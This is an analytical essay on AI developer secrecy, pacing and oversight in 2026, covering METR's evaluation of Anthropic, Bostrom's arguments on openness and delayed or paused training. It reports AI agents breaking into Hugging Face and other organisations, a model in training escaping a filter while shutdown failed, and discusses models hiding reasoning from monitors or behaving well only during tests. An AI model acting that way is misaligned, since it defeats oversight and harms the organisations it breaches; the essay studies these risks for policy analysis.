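In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October gives an idea of what they could do. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the assessment separate from the September commitment but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

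According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, METR had access to measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, test results for internal models, forecasts for future models and interviews with staff. The public learned that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but was very unsure of that figure.

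Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." Even the published conclusions give rivals a hint, because METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration.

Rivals also learned about systems they couldn't have seen otherwise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased models that had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The report appeared on 5 November, so the newest model had stayed hidden for about two months at most. In one of the less favourable cases calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing could continue despite a longer lag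 of about five months.

METR's measurement of speed is less useful for verifying restraint. Suppose a developer promises to go at half speed and an evaluator estimates that it is doing so. If that estimate has the same relative uncertainty as METR's, the true speed could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters of full speed. The evaluator would probably notice if the developer were going at full speed, but could easily miss a moderate breach.

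Rivals would also want evaluators to compare companies, which METR has avoided. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety, and it calls for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should learn. A reader's comment below the report points to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the process silently at any time, which would include a company that planned to break an agreement.

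Rivals would learn even less from audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties. The auditors may learn how a company tests and guards its systems, but a rival might learn only that the company passed. Passing also wouldn't show that the company was restraining its pace, because the Accord sets no limit on speed.

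A calculation in Gan's paper shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose audits led all three companies in the model to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent if they kept racing, and to about 4 per cent if they also followed a common rule on speed. The Accord could still become a way to agree on such a rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has linked Pachocki's proposal to the signatories' promise to establish safety standards.

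Regulators can demand information that companies wouldn't publish. METR has summarised the main provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Under SB 53, large developers send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European code asks developers to document a model's architecture, training process and computing power, and the EU's AI Office can request this in confidence. Rivals don't see this information, but a regulator with documents from several companies could compare them and report whether each had kept to a limit. Chinese and American developers might not believe reports from each other's regulators.

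Financial regulation can discourage disclosure. thezvi thinks Anthropic may find it legally risky to publish perplexity figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. But Anthropic was unusually plain with investors in its filing for the sale, writing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Judging a system without its recipe

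Even with these channels, safety may still require publishing methods, because there is good reason to think overseers can't judge a system from its behaviour alone. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained, and the main ways of auditing their aims to become less reliable. A model that behaves well only during tests will pass them, so an overseer needs to know what its training encouraged.

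Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has harmful hidden aims. A monitor that never raises false alarms reads the model's written reasoning and finds nothing. If the developer never trained the model to make this reasoning look good, the monitor might catch 80 per cent of models with such aims, and the clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If the developer did train it that way, the monitor might catch only 10 per cent, and the chance is still about 18 per cent. The evaluator can't tell how much a clean result should lower the estimate without knowing how the developer trained the model.

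Architecture can matter too. If part of a model's reasoning never appears as text, the monitor might miss it, and an evaluator who doesn't know this could trust a clean result too much.

This is an argument for showing methods to overseers in confidence, which doesn't require publishing them. But confidentiality leaves few people to find mistakes. METR said that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have done better, but the redactions prevent them from trying. Adding evaluators makes errors easier to find but leaks more likely, especially if the same people see several companies' methods.

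Confidential oversight also can't reproduce the slowdown that Gan finds when all companies publish their findings at once. Gan distinguishes this from monitoring how much computing power companies use for safety, which doesn't make any findings public. An evaluator who knew every company's methods might catch a company that exceeded a limit on development speed, but without such a limit each company would still gain by going faster.

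## Why early and late disclosure have different effects

Even a developer that shows its methods only to trusted overseers can't keep them from rivals forever, because staff change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries. The harm from publishing a method therefore depends on how soon a dangerous system follows. If that system is ten years away, every serious competitor will probably have the method by then anyway. If it is six months away, publication may give rivals something they couldn't have found in time. Bostrom accepted that his main argument against publishing methods might not apply to openness at the time he was writing, if advanced AI was still reasonably far off.

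### How long a method would have stayed secret

Suppose a method has the same chance of reaching rivals each month while it is secret, and stays secret for two years on average. The chance that it is still secret at the final stage, t years later, is e^(−t/2). Suppose also that publishing it would cut the leader's lead from nine months to four, as in the earlier example, unless rivals already have it. The expected loss of lead at the final stage is then 5 × e^(−t/2) months.

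| Time from publication to the final stage | Chance that the method would still have been secret | Expected loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5% | About a week |
| 3 years | 22% | 1.1 months |
| 1 year | 61% | 3.0 months |
| 6 months | 78% | 3.9 months |

The two-year average is only a guess, and DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. If secrets lasted six months on average, publishing a year ahead would shorten the lead by about three weeks.

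The calculation makes early publication look better than it is in one respect. It includes only whether rivals have the method at the end, but a rival that gets it three years early can spend those years improving on it. Bostrom also thought that early openness could become a norm, or lead to commitments that developers couldn't easily back out of, which would keep the race close later.

### Short-term and medium-term effects

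In the short term, publication lets more people use techniques that already exist. Copying software or an algorithm costs almost nothing, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Bostrom expected only a small economic gain from this, because so much AI research was already public. That reason is weaker now that the leading developers withhold most of their methods.

He also concluded that faster progress would probably be good in itself over the short and medium term. He thought wider economic gains would probably outweigh the harms from autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, as they had with earlier automation. For example, road accidents killed about 1.2 million people a year, and he thought self-driving vehicles might eventually make them rare.

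The medium term is long enough for people to do new research and put it to use, so it matters who will pay for that research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic argument that inventors should have a temporary monopoly because, although it raises prices for a while, companies may not invest in the next invention without it.

Suppose a research project costs $50 million and earns its developer $10 million a month until rivals copy the result. If copying takes nine months, the project earns $90 million and is worth doing. If publication cuts that to four months, it earns $40 million, and a company that cares only about profit won't start it.

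Secrecy also wastes money. If three developers each spend $50 million on the same project without telling the others, they spend $150 million on one discovery. If they shared their results, one project would be enough, and the other $100 million could fund different research, as long as somebody still paid for the first project.

Bostrom listed several reasons why companies might still pay for research that they publish. A company can profit from a published idea if the idea makes something it owns more valuable. A mining company, for example, gains from a new extraction technique even if its competitors can copy it. For an AI developer, the asset could be data centres. A company can also trade on news of a breakthrough before anyone else has it. Good researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory can hire them more easily.

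A rule that makes every developer publish has different effects from one developer's decision to open up. Under a rule, all developers can expect to lose their temporary monopolies, so they have less reason to invest. If one developer opens up out of altruism, its rivals keep their monopolies and get its findings for free. Bostrom therefore thought a single developer's openness would plausibly speed progress, especially in theory and general techniques, but he couldn't tell whether a rule would speed or slow it.

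The single-developer case is also uncertain. Bostrom cites an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions sometimes crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. A company might not spend $50 million on a better tool if it expects a charity to give away one that is nearly as good.

In Gan's model, companies that publish everything immediately slow down because extra research no longer puts any of them ahead. Schumpeter feared a drop in investment for much the same reason. Anyone worried about a race may welcome the slowdown, since it helps if safety research needs more time. If faster AI is mostly a benefit, however, the slowdown is a drawback.

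### Long-term effects

Bostrom used "the long term" to mean the arrival of AI that matches or far exceeds people in general ability. He judged openness by its effect on the control problem, which is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and on the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Openness about methods could bring advanced AI sooner, but Bostrom thought this effect fairly weak, since a little more openness wouldn't change the date much. It is also unclear whether earlier arrival would be good or bad. In 2017 he thought the field of AI safety was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole, so a delay would have given safety work time to catch up. But safe superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and it could start doing so sooner if it arrived sooner.

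Bostrom gave much more weight to the closer race and the lost option to pause. A closer race near the end makes the control problem harder, but its effect on the political problem is mixed. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which most people would welcome. It also makes the world less likely to end up with what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a world government or a dictatorship.

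Bostrom worried more about a world without a singleton than a world with one. If attack becomes much easier than defence, many independent powers are unlikely to refrain from attacking forever. They might also compete by running ever more digital workers, until each one earned only enough to pay for its own electricity and hardware. If those workers could suffer, nobody would have the authority to stop it. For these reasons, he judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall, if the aim is to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects).

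Openness about capabilities makes it more likely that a government will nationalise a leading AI project, because the government can see when it would need to act to take control. Publishing methods makes nationalisation less likely, because it spreads the work across more companies and countries.

### Whose benefit counts

How one judges late publication depends on whether the goal is to help people alive now or to protect all future generations. Bostrom points out that almost 1 per cent of people die each year, so getting advanced AI sooner could matter a great deal to people alive now, if it brought much longer or better lives.

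Suppose advanced AI arrives in ten years, when about 90 per cent of the people now alive will still be living, and has an 80 per cent chance of going well. A person alive today then has a 72 per cent chance of benefiting. If publication brings the date forward by six months, about 90.5 per cent will still be living, but the gain disappears if publication also raises the risk of disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points. So even somebody who cares only about people alive now shouldn't accept much extra danger to get advanced AI sooner.

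Publication could justify far more risk if it led to wider sharing of the benefits. Suppose that, when AI goes well, ordinary people have a 60 per cent chance of getting a share of the benefits, and publication raises this to 70 per cent. With the date unchanged, people alive now would benefit on balance as long as publication added less than about 11 percentage points of risk. Bostrom mentions this possibility in a note. For one person, getting some share of an enormously rich future probably matters much more than the size of the share.

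Someone who gives future generations equal weight would see this differently. A disaster would prevent all of those generations from living, and six months is negligible compared with the length of the future. Speed would matter mainly because it shortens exposure to other existential risks. If those risks came to 0.1 per cent a year, arriving six months earlier would avoid only 0.05 percentage points of risk. Adding eleven points of risk would be far too much, unless capture by a small group would be almost as bad for the future as extinction.

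Early publication is mostly good by both standards, since it brings economic benefits and only slightly reduces the leader's later lead. The standards differ mainly on publication near the end of the race.

### Starting open and closing later

A developer could therefore publish while advanced AI is far away and stop as it gets close. Bostrom thought this might bring the early benefits of openness without the later harms, but it has a serious drawback. Openness can calm a race by assuring rivals that they will share in the result even if they lose. A developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes gives them no such assurance, and it has the most reason to stop when the result is most valuable.

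Rivals who understand this will use the papers published now but won't count on later ones. The policy doesn't reduce the reward for finishing first, so they have as much reason to hurry as before, and the published methods help them work faster. It may still narrow the gap between rivals in the early years.

Bostrom suggested ways to provide reassurance without publishing methods, including joint research ventures and developers owning shares in one another. A company that owns a fifth of its rival gets a fifth of the rival's profits even if it has published nothing, and it keeps its stake if either company stops publishing.

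The policy also depends on timing. If secrets last two years on average, a developer that wants most of its important methods to still be secret when the final stage begins must close about a year ahead, so it has to recognise that the stage is approaching. Bostrom noted that if closing is harder than opening, it may be wiser to start closed and keep the option to open later. Staff who joined an open laboratory because they could publish may resist or leave if it closes.

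### How OpenAI closed

OpenAI is the best-known developer to have started open and become closed later. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. His email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also suggested a non-profit structure through which the technology would belong to the world.

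OpenAI's founding statement (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. It also called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quoted this line with the word "safely" at the end, but the version on OpenAI's website does not include that word.

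Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, privately emailed his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer (UPI, 2024). He feared that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one. He wrote that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

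Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which released the exchange while defending itself against his lawsuit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing that email, but it dates from 2016, so the company didn't invent the plan afterwards to excuse its secrecy. The email also shows why a rival shouldn't have taken the founding statement as a guarantee, because Sutskever was already planning for OpenAI to eventually stop publishing its science.

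OpenAI made the plan public in its 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and to share more safety and policy research instead. OpenAI also pledged to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, which might have reassured some rivals. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and didn't name anyone else who could decide whether a project qualified.

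The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the Charter and the risk that people might use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give others time to discuss the risks.

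OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first had 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next about a quarter. By the time OpenAI released the full version later in 2019, others had already released larger language models. Withholding GPT-2 therefore gained less than a year. It might have gained more time if OpenAI had also kept the method secret, but competitors could already learn roughly what to build from the paper.

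In the same year, 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits, according to The Fletcher School. By 2024 Microsoft's investment had passed $13 billion. OpenAI now had investors who would lose money if a competitor copied its work.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the method as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, giving competition and safety as the reasons. It says OpenAI planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

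Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's secrecy was primarily about competition. In another interview, reported in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous. Some people suspected a third reason, that OpenAI was hiding copyrighted training data to avoid lawsuits. Sutskever replied that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters.

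He also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. That is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, which recommended openness as a temporary policy, because if the plan was always to stop sharing research openly, then stopping didn't correct a mistake.

OpenAI did become less open as AI got closer, but according to Sutskever, it closed in 2023 mainly because its work had become valuable. A company that closes for commercial reasons may do so years before its methods are dangerous, and its secrecy may not give it much of a lead by the time they are. By 2026 Anthropic was nearly level with OpenAI, so whatever advantage OpenAI gained by keeping GPT-4's methods secret had mostly disappeared. Meanwhile, outsiders had less information about the model. One critic told Vincent that people couldn't judge where it would fail without knowing its training data.

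OpenAI has wavered on this policy since. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's success, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he was in favour and said the company was on the wrong side of history about openness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* adds that some colleagues disagreed, that a change wasn't a top priority, and that he expected a smaller lead over competitors than before. A company with a smaller lead gives up less by being open, which may partly explain his change of tone.

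In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) now calls the worry about releasing GPT-2 misplaced. He doesn't mention publishing research or repeat the pledge to stop and help a rival, but he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. He promises that the company will be open about when and why its principles change. That is honest, but it gives rivals no more assurance than they had in 2018.

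### Where 2026 falls

Nobody knows how far away the final stage is. The most direct evidence is how much AI already speeds up AI research. If that speedup is large and growing, there would be little time between publishing a method and the arrival of systems that make the method dangerous.

Anthropic and METR both estimate roughly a doubling in speed, but METR worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

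The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR credited AI with most of it at Anthropic, while Pachocki credited automation with a smaller share at OpenAI. The two companies may differ. If METR is right, each better model should speed up work on the next, and the final stage could arrive much sooner than past progress suggests. There is less reason to expect this if Pachocki's account is closer to the truth for the industry, though he too thinks AI could soon speed up research sharply.

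The measurements are doubtful too. Anthropic's tests and staff surveys are weak, and a company may want to seem close to a breakthrough if it is selling shares, or further away if it fears regulation. Knowing how much a developer's research has sped up also isn't enough to work out how close it is to the final stage. A developer that was ten years away could still be five years away after its research doubled in speed.

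Even so, the acceleration changes when it is safe to publish. If the final stage was three years away at the old pace, it is 18 months away at twice the speed, or 12 to 28 months away across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. If secrets last two years on average, doubling the speed means the chance that a method would still be secret when the final stage begins is 47 per cent instead of 22, and the expected loss of lead is 2.4 months instead of 1.1. The increase is smaller if AI also helps rivals rediscover methods faster. But AI doesn't make staff change jobs sooner, so secrets probably won't leak twice as fast just because research is twice as fast.

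The answer also depends on the method. Disclosing a method in 2026 already counts as late if it mainly makes models better at hacking, since Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws. But Ai2 can publish the recipe for a model with two or three billion parameters without narrowing the gaps between frontier developers, because they probably know most of what is in it.

For frontier methods, it seems safer to assume that the final stage may be near, because a developer that publishes a method too soon can't take it back. A developer that waits too long can still publish later, though the delay leads to some duplicated research and less outside scrutiny. But a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would keep the same methods secret, so its secrecy is no evidence that it will spend the extra time on safety.

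## Whether developers in the lead use it for caution

Keeping methods secret can give the leading developer more time, but that time improves safety only if the developer slows down and does safety work. The case for secrecy rests on the assumption that it will. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training and held back finished models, so their conduct can now be compared with that assumption.

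### What would count as evidence

A delayed release is good evidence that developers use their lead for caution if it meets four conditions. The developer must give something up by delaying, because a company that lacks the chips to serve a new model would hold it back anyway. The developer must also choose the delay while ahead, give a safety reason at the time, and use the delay for safety work, since six months spent building the next model would not make anyone safer.

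Bostrom's argument depends on the leading developer slowing development, which uses up part of its lead. A company that only delays a finished model's release may prevent misuse, but it can still use the model to write code and train a successor. Its lead in capability doesn't shrink, and may grow, because rivals can't train on the model's answers.

The table lists the main cases. The positions are approximate because the two companies had similar scores on public indexes and neither could see all of the other's internal models.

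| Date in 2026 | Developer and position | Trigger | Delay | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic, ahead in hacking ability by its own account | Claude Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws | About four months before general release | OpenAI prepared a similar product for selected partners |
| August | OpenAI, level with Anthropic or just behind | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | Anthropic paused some training too, then released Claude Fable 5.1 |
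| August | Anthropic, level with OpenAI or just ahead | Probably its own models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for its riskier training environments | OpenAI restarted its largest run |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, level with Anthropic or just behind | A model in training that reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| From 28 September | OpenAI, level with Anthropic or just behind | GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised behaviour in tests | No public release in October as planned | Anthropic and Google released new models |
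| November to January | Anthropic, at or near the front | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks for training the next model, and an open-ended hold on some releases | OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence |

### Withheld releases

Anthropic's handling of Mythos comes close to using a lead for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a reply that Amodei posted on X in October. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Until then, only selected partners could use them, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

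It is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos. iPress' *Модель, яка "лякає"*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, points out that Mythos was large and expensive to run, and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. A company short of chips loses less by restricting a model. The restriction also made it harder for Chinese developers to distil Mythos, which protected Anthropic's business as well as the public.

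Anthropic gave up part of its commercial lead, which is different from its technical lead. Suppose its rivals needed six months to match Mythos. By waiting four months to sell it, Anthropic cut the time it would have the best model on the market from six months to two. But its rivals still needed six months of work to catch up, so Anthropic hadn't used any of its technical lead for safety research.

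The wait did give defenders time. Constantin (2026) notes in *I take responsibility* that by October Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI stopped the rollout on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns. This was planned caution, since the company acted on a problem found in a test before release. But OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead, and after the Hugging Face incident it had strong reasons of its own not to sell customers an agent that exceeded its instructions.

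On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still used GPT-6.1 Astra as its example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says they slow its releases. It divides a model's development and use into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. It reviews safety before each new stage, so employees may already be using a model that isn't ready for customers.

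### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the August pause: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that the unreleased Astra might cross the threshold for critical hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The pause was therefore partly a response to a failure and partly a precaution of the kind a company can plan in advance. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

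Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, said the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

OpenAI's September pause was purely a reaction to an incident. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training, trying to identify somebody mentioned in a blog, got through a badly filtered internet service and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown had failed.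 OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI used the time for safety work. It added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the model, and now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI had AI agents attack its own training systems, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection.

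These pauses are weak evidence of how a developer would use a long lead, because a company whose agent has just escaped needs to find out how, whatever its position in the race, and it also has regulators and lawsuits to think about. But they count against a strong version of Bostrom's argument, in which a developer with close rivals can't stop at all. OpenAI stopped twice in about two months without a clear lead, and Anthropic released a new model each time. A close race seems to leave room for pauses of days or weeks, but Bostrom's example needed six months.

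### A planned delay to the next model

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one in the table that slows development and wasn't prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

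Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company is using the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving the data and environments it trains models on and, before adopting a major new algorithm, checking whether people will still be able to monitor the model.

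Some of this work protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. The company has built restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal, and it plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. People who think secrecy gives careful developers time will count this as safety work, but those who doubt that developers will use the time for caution may see it as the company protecting its property.

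The delay is also partial, since smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic has separately limited internal use of one model while it finishes testing, which goes further than withholding a model from customers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also stopped general release of new advanced models. However, it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

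Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it is giving up about half its lead. The benefit could still be small. In Gan's model, which is based on the AI Futures Project's example, a complete six-week pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 71 per cent.

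Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The best evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

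Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

### A promise to pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause under a set condition, not just at its own discretion, and it made no exception for a close race. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment, to pause training temporarily if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures.

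Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, pauses no longer apply if the company believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. Version 3.0 covers competitors in a separate appendix, and the version of 8 July keeps an appendix with the same title.

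GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's main reason as a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic alone stopped to add safeguards, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments no longer made sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

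Anthropic's rules reflect the idea of a safety margin. The company evidently thinks that its position in the race affects how cautious it can be.

The condition also means that a close race can remove the obligation to pause. Only one developer can be in the lead at a time, so if every company adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any one time. When the top two are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic nearly were in June 2026, neither has to pause, even if each would have done so with a clear lead. Publishing methods would make such ties more common.

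Secrecy also makes the same rule harder to apply. Anthropic has to judge whether it leads, and it can't see everything its rivals have built in private. A company that is six months ahead may keep going because it fears a hidden rival, even if its own secret methods have given it the lead that its promise requires.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Readers discussing *responsible scaling policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued over whether an earlier description of such commitments had ever implied that a developer would stop alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between developers harder. He gives the company credit for saying so in advance.

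By Amodei's own account, American developers were close together at the time of the November delay, so Anthropic was willing to slow down a little without a long lead. But Anthropic can end this delay whenever it decides it has done enough, so rivals can't plan around it as they could around a binding promise.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down together. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

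He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No company has a lead that long, so his plan depends on others. It has three steps:

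1. Each company gives embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.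 Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Outside evaluators can check whether a company is slowing down, but their access doesn't itself slow development. In September, two companies promised to let evaluators in, but neither promised in these exchanges to slow its AI development unilaterally. The plan's later steps also looked unlikely, because President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

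Anthropic went further in November. Besides delaying pretraining, it began an experiment in which, except for safety work, it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The difference between a 14-day wait and a 60-day wait could be large. The three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each had advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would have left about four weeks for each to help build the next. With a 60-day wait, the newest model would never have been available for that work.

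OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the post contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

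### Why a leader might spend its time on capability

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is the wrong person to decide how fast AI should go. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its products could compete for a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei is sincere, society shouldn't rely on a company in that position to police itself.

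Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made a more detailed complaint, listing recent Anthropic actions that included creating an in-house chip design team, signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, and using much of that power to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and mostly predated his call for pacing. He listed nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic money. For instance, Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its filters against biological weapons are so strict that competitors advertise their looser ones. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

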